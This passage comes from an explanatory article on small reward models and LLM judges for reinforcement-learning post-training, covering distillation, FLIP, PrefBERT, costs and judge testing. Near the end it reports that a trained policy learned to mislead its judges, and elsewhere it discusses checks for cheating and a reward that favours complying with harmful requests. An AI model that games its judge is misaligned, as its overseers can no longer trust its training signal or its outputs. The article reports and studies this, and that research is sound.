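They used this method to combine three specialist judges, for mathematics, code and safety, into one judge with 7 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the combined judge averaged 81.3%, the same as the three specialists in their own fields. A judge trained by reinforcement learning on all three fields at once scored 78.7%. The specialists were as large as the combined judge, so the experiment replaced three judges with one but didn't produce a smaller judge. Grading with the combined judge also takes a lot of compute, because it wrote an average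 of about 4,400 tokens per judgment, while TinyJudge's specialists write only a verdict.

### Inherited errors and missing specialists

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a distilled judge inherits its teacher's systematic errors. If Gemini regularly passes apologies that politely blame the customer, the style specialist will learn to rate such apologies as warm. Comparing the specialist with Gemini won't reveal the error, because both will make it. Only people, or a reference judge with different weaknesses, could find it.

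Random errors are less of a problem, because a student that learns from thousands of labels can pick up the general pattern without copying some of the teacher's mistakes. The student in RM-Distiller did better than its teacher, GPT-4o, at choosing which of two responses followed an instruction (57.9% compared with 50.8%). The rewritten pairs may have helped, because GPT-4o had deliberately improved one version and so didn't have to work out which was better. Ghari and colleagues avoided the teacher's limits by training on human ratings, but this requires ratings for each task, which is the expense that LLM judges were supposed to remove.

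A specialist also works only on the kind of constraint it was built for. Zeng and colleagues count about 41% of the soft constraints in VerInstruct as style, structure or semantics. TinyJudge has no judge for the rest, and each new type would need its own instructions, labels and training. The extra work may be modest, since the eight adapters took an average of three hours each and some needed only a few thousand labels. But the developer has to know in advance which types of constraint users will ask for. If the shop wanted its apology to switch naturally between English and Welsh, none of the three specialists would be trained to grade that.

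## Can a small reward model do without a large judge?

Distilled judges learn from their teachers' verdicts, so they inherit their teachers' errors. A developer can avoid those verdicts by training a small model on people's choices, comparing each response with a good answer to the same instruction, or using only the instruction and the response. In practice, these methods often still use a large model for something else, such as labeling extra data or writing the good answers.

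### Learning from readers' votes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual design. A developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the part that predicts the next token with a layer that turns the model's internal summary of the text into one number. The developer then trains the model on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. Grading a response takes a single pass through the network, and the smallest model in the guide has 350 million parameters.

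The expensive part is collecting the comparisons. For creative writing, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, found a free supply on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They kept stories with at least 10 votes, at least 50 words and no more than 2,048 tokens.
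2. They paired stories written for the same prompt, and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. The winner had to be the newer story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes.
4. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the time.

This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing. The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 395,000 pairs without the third step levelled off at 65% agreement with readers. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the fourth step, levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story.

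| Grader | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained as a scalar reward model | 78% |
| Generative model trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Generative model trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompted | 58% |

Training on readers' choices improved a model of this size by about 20 points and put it ahead of the best large judge in the test. Newer large judges may have closed the gap.

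Copying GPT-4.1's reasoning made the small judge worse. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of taste. GPT-4.1 also agreed with readers less often than the small judge did without reasoning, so it may have been a poor teacher for this task.

The trained models may also have learned one forum's preferences. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, then asked 46 people to compare the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt. The participants chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The reward model was also run on five other tests of writing quality, which mostly compare edited or machine-written texts. Guessing would score 50% on these tests, and the model scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. A developer who wants to grade customer apologies would therefore need comparisons of customer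 apologies, and few companies have thousands of these with votes attached.

A scalar reward model can learn to reward the wrong qualities even when it is trained on the right data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most of the winning responses are detailed or polite, the model may reward those qualities everywhere. It would then give a high score to a polite apology that omits the refund.

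### General reward models below one billion parameters

A general reward model needs comparisons from many kinds of task. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs. They trained even the largest models with only the Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvement came from the data.

People carefully labelled a small set of pairs, using search engines and language models to help check facts and code, because they could not label all 26 million. The researchers trained a reward model on the data collected so far and tested it on this set. They then looked for unlabelled pairs that resembled its mistakes, and several large language models, given similar examples with human labels, labelled those pairs. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The reward models and the large language models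 filtered and labelled the remaining millions without further human help.

The smallest model averaged 70.9 on seven tests of reward models, about the same as GPT-4o (70.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8) when prompted as judges. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, while the best older open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, the same size as the one that beat RLCF's checklists on general tests, averaged 71.2.

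These results partly answer the worry that Gao and colleagues' experiments raised about very small reward models. Better data can make up for a great deal of size, though size still helps. Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, the average rose steadily from 70.9 for the smallest to 79.3 for the one with 8 billion parameters. The Skywork models remove the large judge from the training run, but they still depend on large language models, which supplied many of their labels.

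Small reward models are also weakest at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, which is the skill this kind of grading needs most. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues (2026), is a harder successor to RewardBench with new prompts from people. In most of its categories, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 79.5% at recognizing responses that stay on topic, but only 40.0% at recognizing those that follow precise instructions.

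### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

An ordinary scalar reward model gives each response a single overall score, so a developer can't use it to score warmth alone. In *RLBFF*, an NVIDIA project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that answers a stated question about a response. They started with a dataset in which people had explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about a response.

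People made the judgments, and DeepSeek-V3 only extracted them from their comments. It turned each comment into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each answer, which made invented principles easier to catch. The researchers dropped partly met principles, and kept the rest only when all the annotators of a response had made a similar point. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of these, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9%.

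The scorer receives an instruction, a response and a principle, and the reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If the principle is "warm tone" and the scorer gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 0.4. The scorer can therefore separate a very warm apology from a barely warm one, even though it was trained only on yes-or-no labels.

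The researchers compared the reward model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same instructions and responses, and with a version that reasons before it answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a grader recognizes correct answers. PrincipleBench, which the researchers built from unpublished human labels, also covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Grader | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task |
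|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Yes-or-no scorer | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Yes-or-no scorer with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | over 10 seconds |

Some of the scorer's lead over the Bradley-Terry model comes from the researchers giving it a principle suited to each category of the test. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, its JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. A developer has such a principle whenever the instruction specifies what a response should do, so this is a fair advantage for grading soft constraints.

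The reasoning scorer did better on correctness but almost eight points worse on PrincipleBench. The researchers suspect that reasoning models, which are trained mostly on mathematics and code, give too much weight to whether an answer is right. The two scorers also had different base models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits LitBench, where reasoning lowered agreement with readers. It fits less well with MCJudgeBench, where reasoning made every judge better at deciding whether a response met a constraint.

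RLBFF shows that a fast scorer can follow a stated principle, but its fast scorer has 70 billion parameters, so it does not yet show that a small one can. PrincipleBench also has no category for tone. RLBFF trained a policy with the slow version as the reward, which raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6. The fast version has not been tested in training.

### Comparing a response with a reference

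A small model can compare a response with a good answer to the same instruction. Older measures make this comparison mechanically. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, and BERTScore uses a small language model to compare their words by meaning. Neither learns which differences readers care about.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained an encoder to make the comparison. Their model, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the response together, condenses them into a list of numbers h, and computes

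$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Each training example has a rating s from 1 to 5, and PrefBERT learns to predict (s − 1)/4. A response rated 4 should therefore score 0.75.

PrefBERT's 19,000 training examples came from two datasets, MOCHA and one from the Prometheus project. MOCHA contains people's ratings of how correct an answer is. The paper also refers to human ratings in the Prometheus data, but GPT-4 wrote those, so PrefBERT is partly distilled from GPT-4's judgments.

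The researchers used it as the reward in GRPO for two small Qwen models. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored at least 4.

| Reward | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters | Policy with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% |
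| Scalar reward model with 3 billion parameters | 65.7% | 71.6% |

The mechanical measures made both policies worse. PrefBERT did almost as well as a scalar reward model that was twenty times its size and used no references. Human raters found that the larger model's policies wrote overly long answers, and the length may have inflated their GPT-4 scores. The GPT-4 scores of PrefBERT's policies may also have been inflated, because GPT-4 supplied some of PrefBERT's training labels.

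PrefBERT has a serious limitation for soft constraints because its input does not include the instruction. If the shop asks for a warm apology and the reference is warm, PrefBERT may mark down a cold response for being different. But without the instruction, it cannot distinguish the required warmth from optional details such as the reference's opening words. It could therefore mark down a good apology that takes another approach as much as a cold one.

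### References for an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read both the instruction and the reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models judge pairs of responses from five datasets with human labels. With a basic prompt and no reference, the models' judgments matched the human labels 72.3% of the time. Adding a reference answer by GPT-4o with little guidance raised agreement to 74.0%, and explaining how to use the reference raised it to 79.1%.

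The smallest judges gained the most, but only part of the gain came from the references. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a better prompt alone raised the score by 12 points, from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 72.3%, and adding the reference raised it another five points, to 77.5%. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the reference to the better prompt raised the score by only about one point.

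Shi and colleagues then trained two models that served as their own judges. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference for each of 60,000 instructions, and each model first learned to imitate these. It then wrote five responses per instruction and compared every pair of them, which took 600,000 judgments in all, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
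|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then DPO, ranked by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| Then DPO, ranked by itself without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then DPO, ranked by itself with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Then DPO, ranked by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 |

References improved the model's judging enough to add about five points on each test. It then matched ArmoRM, a trained reward model of the same size that needs no references. A developer who has a suitable reward model therefore gains little from judging with references, though imitating the references was very useful.

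The benefit also depended on the task. References helped both models with coding and mathematics but helped the Qwen model much less with creative tasks, where good answers can differ widely. The benefit for writing an apology probably falls somewhere in between.

Every training instruction needs a reference. In the PrefBERT experiment, the references came from Reddit users, existing web documents and an older OpenAI model. Generating 60,000 references with DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40, or less than a tenth of a cent each. People would need 10,000 hours to write as many at ten minutes each. One reference serves every response to its instruction, so the cost of references doesn't grow with GRPO's group size. Once the references exist, PrefBERT needs one pass of a tiny network per response, while an LLM judge has to process both the reference and the response each time.

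### Working backwards from the response

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, use no human labels, references or checklists. Their method, FLIP, relies on small language models being better at writing than at judging. It works in two steps:

1. A small model reads the response without the instruction, and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it.
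2. A program compares the inferred instruction with the real one and uses their similarity as the reward.

CALIF, the method that kept code-based rewards tied to the request, measures how likely the response is given the request. FLIP works in the opposite direction, from the response to the request.

The similarity measure is F1 over words. The program ignores capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the real instruction has n words left, the inferred one has m, and they share k, then

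$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

Suppose the shop's instruction is "Write a warm apology to a customer, mention the refund and stay under 100 words". The table shows what a small model might infer from three apologies.

| Response | Inferred instruction | Shared words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Write a short, warm apology to a customer and mention the refund | 8 of 9 | 0.76 |
| Cold | Write a short apology to a customer and mention the refund | 7 of 8 | 0.70 |
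| Warm | Write a short, kind apology to a customer and mention the refund | 7 of 9 | 0.67 |

The first warm apology correctly scores higher than the cold one, but the second scores lower, only because the small model wrote "kind" instead of "warm". FLIP gives "warm" no more weight than "to", so its reward for a single soft constraint is likely to be small and noisy.

Comparing meanings instead of words didn't help in the paper's tests. With Qwen3 models of four sizes, F1 picked the best response 37.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for BERTScore and 31.8% for similarity ratings from Qwen3-32B. One explanation is that a response to a slightly different request leads to an instruction with a similar meaning but different key words.

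### FLIP over 13 small models

The researchers tested FLIP on four categories of RewardBench 2, using 13 general-purpose models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On average, FLIP picked the best of four responses 34.5% of the time. The same models picked it 17.3% of the time when they scored each response out of ten, 19.7% when they compared pairs, and 21.0% when they were given all four at once.

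The paper reports this as an improvement of 79.6%, which overstates FLIP's strength. All three rival methods scored below the 25% expected from guessing, largely because ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors. Among usable verdicts only, FLIP scored 40.2% and the best rival 34.3%. A developer needs a usable verdict every time, so the comparison that includes ties and unreadable verdicts is also informative.

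Scores also differ widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. The next table compares three uses of the same base model, Qwen3-0.6B. The Skywork scores come from a public leaderboard with slightly more generous scoring.

| Category | Mark out of ten | FLIP | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 18.8% | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 13.5% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
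| Precise instructions | 11.4% | 24.6% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics | 21.1% | 26.3% | 71.6% |

FLIP is good at recognizing off-topic responses but close to chance at everything else. The trained reward model is better in every category and generates no text, so it should also be faster. Wang, Brahman and colleagues therefore recommend a trained model where one suits the task, and FLIP where there is no preference data or the tasks keep changing. FLIP takes about as much compute per response as prompting the same small model to judge. Its input is shorter because it leaves out the instruction, but it still generates a short explanation and the inferred instruction.

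FLIP also worked as a reward in GRPO. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which practised on 12,000 real requests to chatbots.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.4 | 18.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mark out of ten | 78.0 | 19.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FLIP | 81.3 | 20.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, mark out of ten | 78.2 | 19.6 | 64.1 |
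| Qwen3-4B, FLIP | 78.6 | 20.1 | 64.9 |

FLIP's gains over an ordinary small judge are modest but consistent. But all five tests have answers that a program can check, so they don't show whether FLIP improved tone or style.

The policy did not learn to cheat by repeating the instruction in its responses. The share of IFBench responses that repeated the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3% during training, and the share that paraphrased it stayed at about 35%.

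### Faults that leave no trace in the instruction

FLIP can detect a false statement only if the statement changes the instruction the small model infers. In one of the paper's examples, the request was for 20 animated films from the 1990s. A response that included later films led the model to infer a request for films from 1991 to 2005, and its reward was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a correct list. But if someone asks when the Eiffel Tower was finished, the model would infer the same question from "1889" and "1899", so the wrong answer would receive the same reward as the right one.

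Instructions to leave something out cause a similar problem. If the shop asks for an apology that doesn't blame the courier, a response that obeys gives the small model no evidence of that rule. A response that blames the courier might even lead the model to write "courier" in the inferred instruction, which would match a word in the real one and raise the reward.

FLIP also misjudges some responses for reasons unrelated to their quality. A response in a different language from the instruction may lead to an inferred instruction that shares almost no words with the real one. A response that complies with a harmful request gets a higher reward than one that correctly refuses, because complying makes the request easier to reconstruct. The researchers left safety questions out of their tests for this reason and suggest reversing the reward for them, but a developer would first need a way to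 identify harmful requests.

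## What does each kind of reward cost in a training run?

The formula F + cN separates a judge's one-off cost from its cost per response. The cost per response depends on how many verdicts each response needs and how much text each verdict involves. If a judge grades K criteria separately and repeats each verdict S times, then

$$\text{total cost} = F + N \times K \times S \times T \times p$$

where N is the number of responses, T the number of tokens per verdict and p the price per token. Suppose the shop grades every apology on four criteria and copies RLCF, which scored each item 25 times. It then pays for 100 verdicts per apology.

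Companies usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the cost of one verdict has two parts:

$$Tp = T_{\text{read}}\,p_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{written}}\,p_{\text{written}}$$

Even a judge that answers with a single word has to process the instruction, the response and the criterion, which sets a minimum on the compute it uses.

### The price of one run

Zeng and colleagues trained their TinyJudge policies for 400 steps, with 128 instructions per step and eight responses per instruction. That makes 409,600 responses to grade.

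Judges vary widely in how much they write about each response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason at different lengths. The most thorough wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and the briefest wrote 43. Over the whole run, the most thorough judge would write about 400 million tokens, or 1.2 billion if it graded three criteria separately, while the briefest would write about 18 million.

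*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50, and GPT-5.4 nano cost $0.20 and $1.25. A typical grading request in the study contained about 576 tokens.

| Grader | Tokens written per verdict | One criterion | Three criteria, judged separately |
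|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, long reasoning | 980 | $6,620 | $19,860 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, long reasoning | 980 | $1,990 | $5,960 |
| GPT-5.4, short reasoning | 43 | $855 | $2,570 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, long reasoning | 980 | $550 | $1,650 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, yes or no | 1 | $48 | $143 |
| Code | 0 | close to $0 | close to $0 |

These illustrative figures combine run settings, token counts and prices from three papers, and assume that all three OpenAI models would write verdicts of the same length. The yes-or-no row stands in for a small classifier such as a TinyJudge specialist, which a developer would normally run on their own processors.

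With long reasoning, writing output accounts for 91% of GPT-5.4's cost. With short reasoning, reading input accounts for 69%, so shortening the verdicts further would save little. A developer who wants to spend less needs a cheaper model. Reasoning also takes time. In the TinyJudge timings, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned took 302 milliseconds per response, while a 32-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason took 108.

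A few thousand dollars covers only a small run of 409,600 responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a batch size of 8,192 with 16 responses per instruction, so it would get through that many in at most 50 steps. At the same prices, 100 million responses would cost about $1.6 million with GPT-5.4 and long reasoning, and about $12,000 with nano's one-word verdicts.

A developer who runs an open model pays for processors instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100s (older NVIDIA processors) to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used 3,840 processor-hours. If their batch size of 1,024 is the number of instructions, with eight responses to each, the judge graded about 2,560 responses per processor-hour and would need 160 processor-hours for the example run. It would then be cheaper than GPT-5.4 with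 long reasoning if an A100 costs less than $41 an hour. If the batch size is the number of responses, the judge would need eight times as long, and an A100 would have to cost less than about $5 an hour.

### Fewer tokens and fewer calls

Several recent systems keep the judge but reduce what it writes. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the judge writes one token per criterion, and a program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to get a finer score. The judge uses one of the three processors in each training run. NVIDIA trained the reward model behind *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) with a penalty on reasoning so that it would use fewer tokens.

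*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces the judge's written reasoning with a smaller number of internal steps. Each step is a list of numbers that the judge passes to itself, and this list can carry more information than one word. People can't read these steps directly, so the researchers trained a separate model to turn them into text when someone wants to inspect a verdict.

The number of judge calls can matter as much as their length. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained DecomposeRL's fact-checking policy with rewards that need about four calls for each question the policy asks and one more for the whole response, or about 13 calls for a response with three questions. Because of the number of calls, they cut their pool of claims from 17,000 to about 5,500. They also stored every verdict so that identical requests would not need another call.

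Code can reduce the number of judge calls by filtering responses first. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), a judge checks programming attempts for cheating only if they pass the automatic tests. It reads only the final code change, not the hours of work that may have led to it. The same filter would work less well for the shop's apology, because the policy would get no credit for warmth in apologies that were too long or omitted the refund.

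### What a larger budget buys

Lail measured how much accuracy a developer gains by spending more on a judge. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions graded the four responses in each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 examples, writing a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each response. A tie for first place counted as an error.

Lail then tried a prompt with one added sentence about what mattered in that kind of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. In another version, Lail averaged eight scores per response.

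| Judge | Accuracy | Cost per example | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | $0.013 | 1.0 |
| with a task-specific criterion | 74.7% | $0.014 | 1.1 |
| with eight scores | 81.5% | $0.066 | 5.0 |
| with both | 83.6% | $0.070 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores and a criterion | 81.5% | $0.016 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4% | $0.006 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, one score | 52.3% | $0.001 | 0.1 |

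The criterion added 3.0 points at almost no cost. Averaging eight scores added 9.8 points at five times the cost. The cost rises less than eightfold because OpenAI charges only once for reading the request when a developer asks for several answers to it. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain from eight.

Much of the gain from averaging probably comes from breaking ties. With one score per response, 353 examples ended in a tie, compared with 77 when the judge's score was an average of eight. Averaging removed 276 ties but added only about 170 correct answers, so tie-breaking alone could explain the whole improvement. Breaking ties is still useful in training because tied scores give GRPO no training signal. But a developer with access to the judge's probabilities might get a similar benefit by using them to compute a single expected score.

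The best value in the table is GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores and a criterion, which matched eight scores from the full model at about a quarter of the cost. Having mini grade everything and the full model give extra scores to the uncertain cases did worse, reaching 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost of the baseline.

Results were much weaker on precise instructions, the category closest to constraint-following. GPT-5.4 got 34.0% of these examples right with one score, 32.1% with the added criterion and 48.8% with both the criterion and eight scores. The criterion here was only to check every explicit constraint, with none of them listed, so it helped much less than a checklist would. Lail also switched off the models' longer reasoning, which may have lowered accuracy in every setup.

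At these prices, grading the example run would cost about $1,360 with one score per response and $6,790 with eight. Eight short verdicts from GPT-5.4 cost about as much as one 980-token verdict. No one has compared the two as rewards on the same policy, so it isn't clear which is the better use of the money.

### Comparing responses in pairs

All of these estimates assume that the judge scores one response at a time. A pairwise judge can separate two apologies that would both get 7 out of 10, but it needs many more calls. A group of G responses contains

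$$\frac{G(G-1)}{2}$$

different pairs. Eight responses need 8 separate scores but 28 comparisons, and 16 responses need 120. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the response that comes first, the number doubles again.

Liu and colleagues tried pairwise comparison with groups of eight responses. Each response's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training took about six times as long as it did with each response scored separately on the same processors, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments.

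NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) avoids most of the comparisons by arranging the responses in a ring. The judge compares response 1 with response 2, response 2 with response 3, and so on, and finally the last response with the first. Sixteen responses need 16 comparisons this way, instead of 120 for every pair. Each response appears in two comparisons, once in each position.

Two wins or losses would say little about a response, so the judge also gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of a response's scores from its two comparisons. If the two responses in a pair get the same score, a ranking r from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better) separates them:

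$$s_1 \leftarrow s_1 + (3.5 - r), \qquad s_2 \leftarrow s_2 + (r - 3.5)$$

For example, if two apologies both score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first ends up with 5.5 and the second with 2.5.

*IRPM* (2026) describes two other shortcuts. In a knockout tournament, the number of comparisons grows roughly as G log G. The other method compares one reference response with each of the rest, which takes only seven comparisons for a group of eight. But if the judge only names the winner and the reference is a poor apology, the other seven may all win, in which case the policy learns nothing about which of them is best.

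*IRPM* uses comparisons only while training the judge. The judge grades the better and worse responses separately, several times each, and earns a reward when the better one gets higher grades. The trained judge can then score one response at a time during policy training, which moves the cost of comparison from c to F.

The shortcuts may lose useful information. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later NVIDIA model, follows a recipe similar to Nano's but goes back to comparing every pair, "to ensure the training signals are of high quality". This takes a lot of compute, because its judge has 235 billion parameters and reasons about each pair before giving a verdict.

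### The cost of waiting

The token price of a judge doesn't include the time that other processors sit idle until it returns its verdicts, and that time can be expensive even if the tokens are cheap.

Zeng and colleagues trained each policy on 64 processors. The first 100 steps took 16.5 hours longer with Qwen3-32B as the judge than with code alone. If the pace stayed the same for all 400 steps, Qwen3-32B would add about 4,200 processor-hours to the run, and TinyJudge's specialists would add about 300.

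A developer who pays another company to run the judge may still be unable to buy verdicts fast enough at the prices in the table, because providers limit how many requests a customer can make. Each step of the example run sends 1,024 requests almost at once, or 3,072 with three separate criteria. Zeng and colleagues consider commercial models impractical as judges during training because of these limits.

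Judging can overlap with sampling, the stage in which the policy writes its responses, as it does in TinyJudge. Suppose a step takes 10 minutes for sampling, 4 for judging and 2 for updating the policy, or 16 minutes in sequence. If the judge has its own processors and grades each response as soon as it is complete, most verdicts will be ready when sampling ends, and the step will take little more than 12 minutes. The number of tokens stays the same, so overlapping saves time but doesn't make the verdicts cheaper.

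*APRIL* (2025) reports that sampling takes more than 90% of total running time in reinforcement learning, and that a few very long responses can leave most processors idle. A judge can grade the short responses while the long ones are still being generated. A pairwise judge can do less of this early grading because it can't start on a pair until both responses are complete.

Large training systems run sampling and training at the same time. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed 16 open-source libraries that do this. They sample and train on separate processors and store finished responses for the trainer, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest one. Beam's developers needed such a system because half of its attempts at a task took more than about 12 minutes, and roughly one training step in five included an attempt that had taken more than six hours.

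In such a system, training continues while a slow judge grades responses, but the data gets older. By the time a response has a reward, the policy that generated it has already changed. Beam's trainer was on average five updates ahead of the policy that had generated its training text. A slower judge would widen that gap.

### When distillation pays for itself

A distilled judge breaks even after

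$$N^{*} = \frac{F}{c_{\text{large}} - c_{\text{small}}}$$

responses. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on about 164,000 labels. If GPT-5.4 supplied them at 980 tokens each, they would cost about $2,650. (The labels in the experiment came from an open model, which may have been cheaper.) Training a judge to give its score immediately took one or two passes through the data, each about 10 hours on eight A100s, or at most 160 processor-hours in total.

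The price of an A100 varies, so the next table gives the break-even point at $1 and at $10 an hour. It assumes that the distilled judge costs as much per response as a one-word verdict from GPT-5.4 nano.

| Judge that the distilled one replaces | Cost per response | Break-even at $1 an hour | Break-even at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, long reasoning | 1.6 cents | 175,000 responses | 265,000 responses |
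| GPT-5.4 mini, long reasoning | 0.5 cents | 594,000 responses | 898,000 responses |
| GPT-5.4, short reasoning | 0.2 cents | 1.4 million responses | 2.2 million responses |

With 409,600 responses per run, distillation would pay for itself within the first run if the alternative was GPT-5.4 with long reasoning, by the second or third run if it was GPT-5.4 mini, and between the fourth and the sixth if it was GPT-5.4 with short verdicts. So the case for distillation depends heavily on whether the developer needs long reasoning from a large model.

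The cost also depends on the number of labels. One of DecomposeRL's eight adapters was trained on only 1,200 labels, which would cost about $19 at the same price per label. Grading three criteria separately triples the saving per response, but it also triples F if each criterion needs its own specialist and labels, so the break-even point does not change.

A distilled judge that reasons takes much more compute to train. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages, which together took between 800 and 1,520 processor-hours. It also saves less compute per response because it writes out its reasoning each time.

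The calculation leaves out several costs. Someone has to test the new judge against human labels, and the first version may not be good enough. If the policy starts to write in ways the training data didn't cover, the judge may need new labels. Every new type of constraint also needs another round of distillation. A team that reuses the same specialists for years would easily pass the break-even point, but one that adds a new kind of request every month might never reach it.

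The largest omission is the harm a wrong reward can do. Training one of Liu and colleagues' policies took 3,840 processor-hours, not counting the judge. If the policy learns something undesirable from the judge and has to be discarded, the developer loses at least 24 times the processor time used to train the judge.

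## Does a judge that scores well in tests train a good model?

Training a policy costs far more than testing a judge, so developers usually test the judge first by measuring how closely it agrees with grades that people or a stronger model have already given to a set of responses. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, checked whether this agreement predicts how the policy turns out. Judges with nearly the same test scores produced very different policies, and the policy that looked most impressive had learned to mislead its judges.

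### One reference judge and its copies

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model stands in for people, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

1. gpt-oss grades about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Its prompt puts precise instruction-following first, and asks for a very low grade if a response seems written to win a high one.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learn to reproduce these grades. Some write only the grade, while others reason first.
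3. Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) train against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 other instructions.
4. During training, both the small judge and gpt-oss grade the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions kept out of training.

The reasoning judges learned in two stages. They first imitated gpt-oss's written reasoning and its grades, and then practised with GRPO. If gpt-oss gave a response the grade s and the judge gave it ŝ, the judge's reward was

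$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

When the correct grade was 8, a judge received a reward of 0.99 for giving a 7, 0.56 for giving a 2, and −1 for giving no valid grade. The second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly, which cut the share of unusable verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

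D_o is the average squared difference between the two judges' grades for the same response, and D_e is the average squared difference between grades paired at random. Identical judges score 1, and a judge that grades at random scores about 0. The figures below are multiplied by 100.

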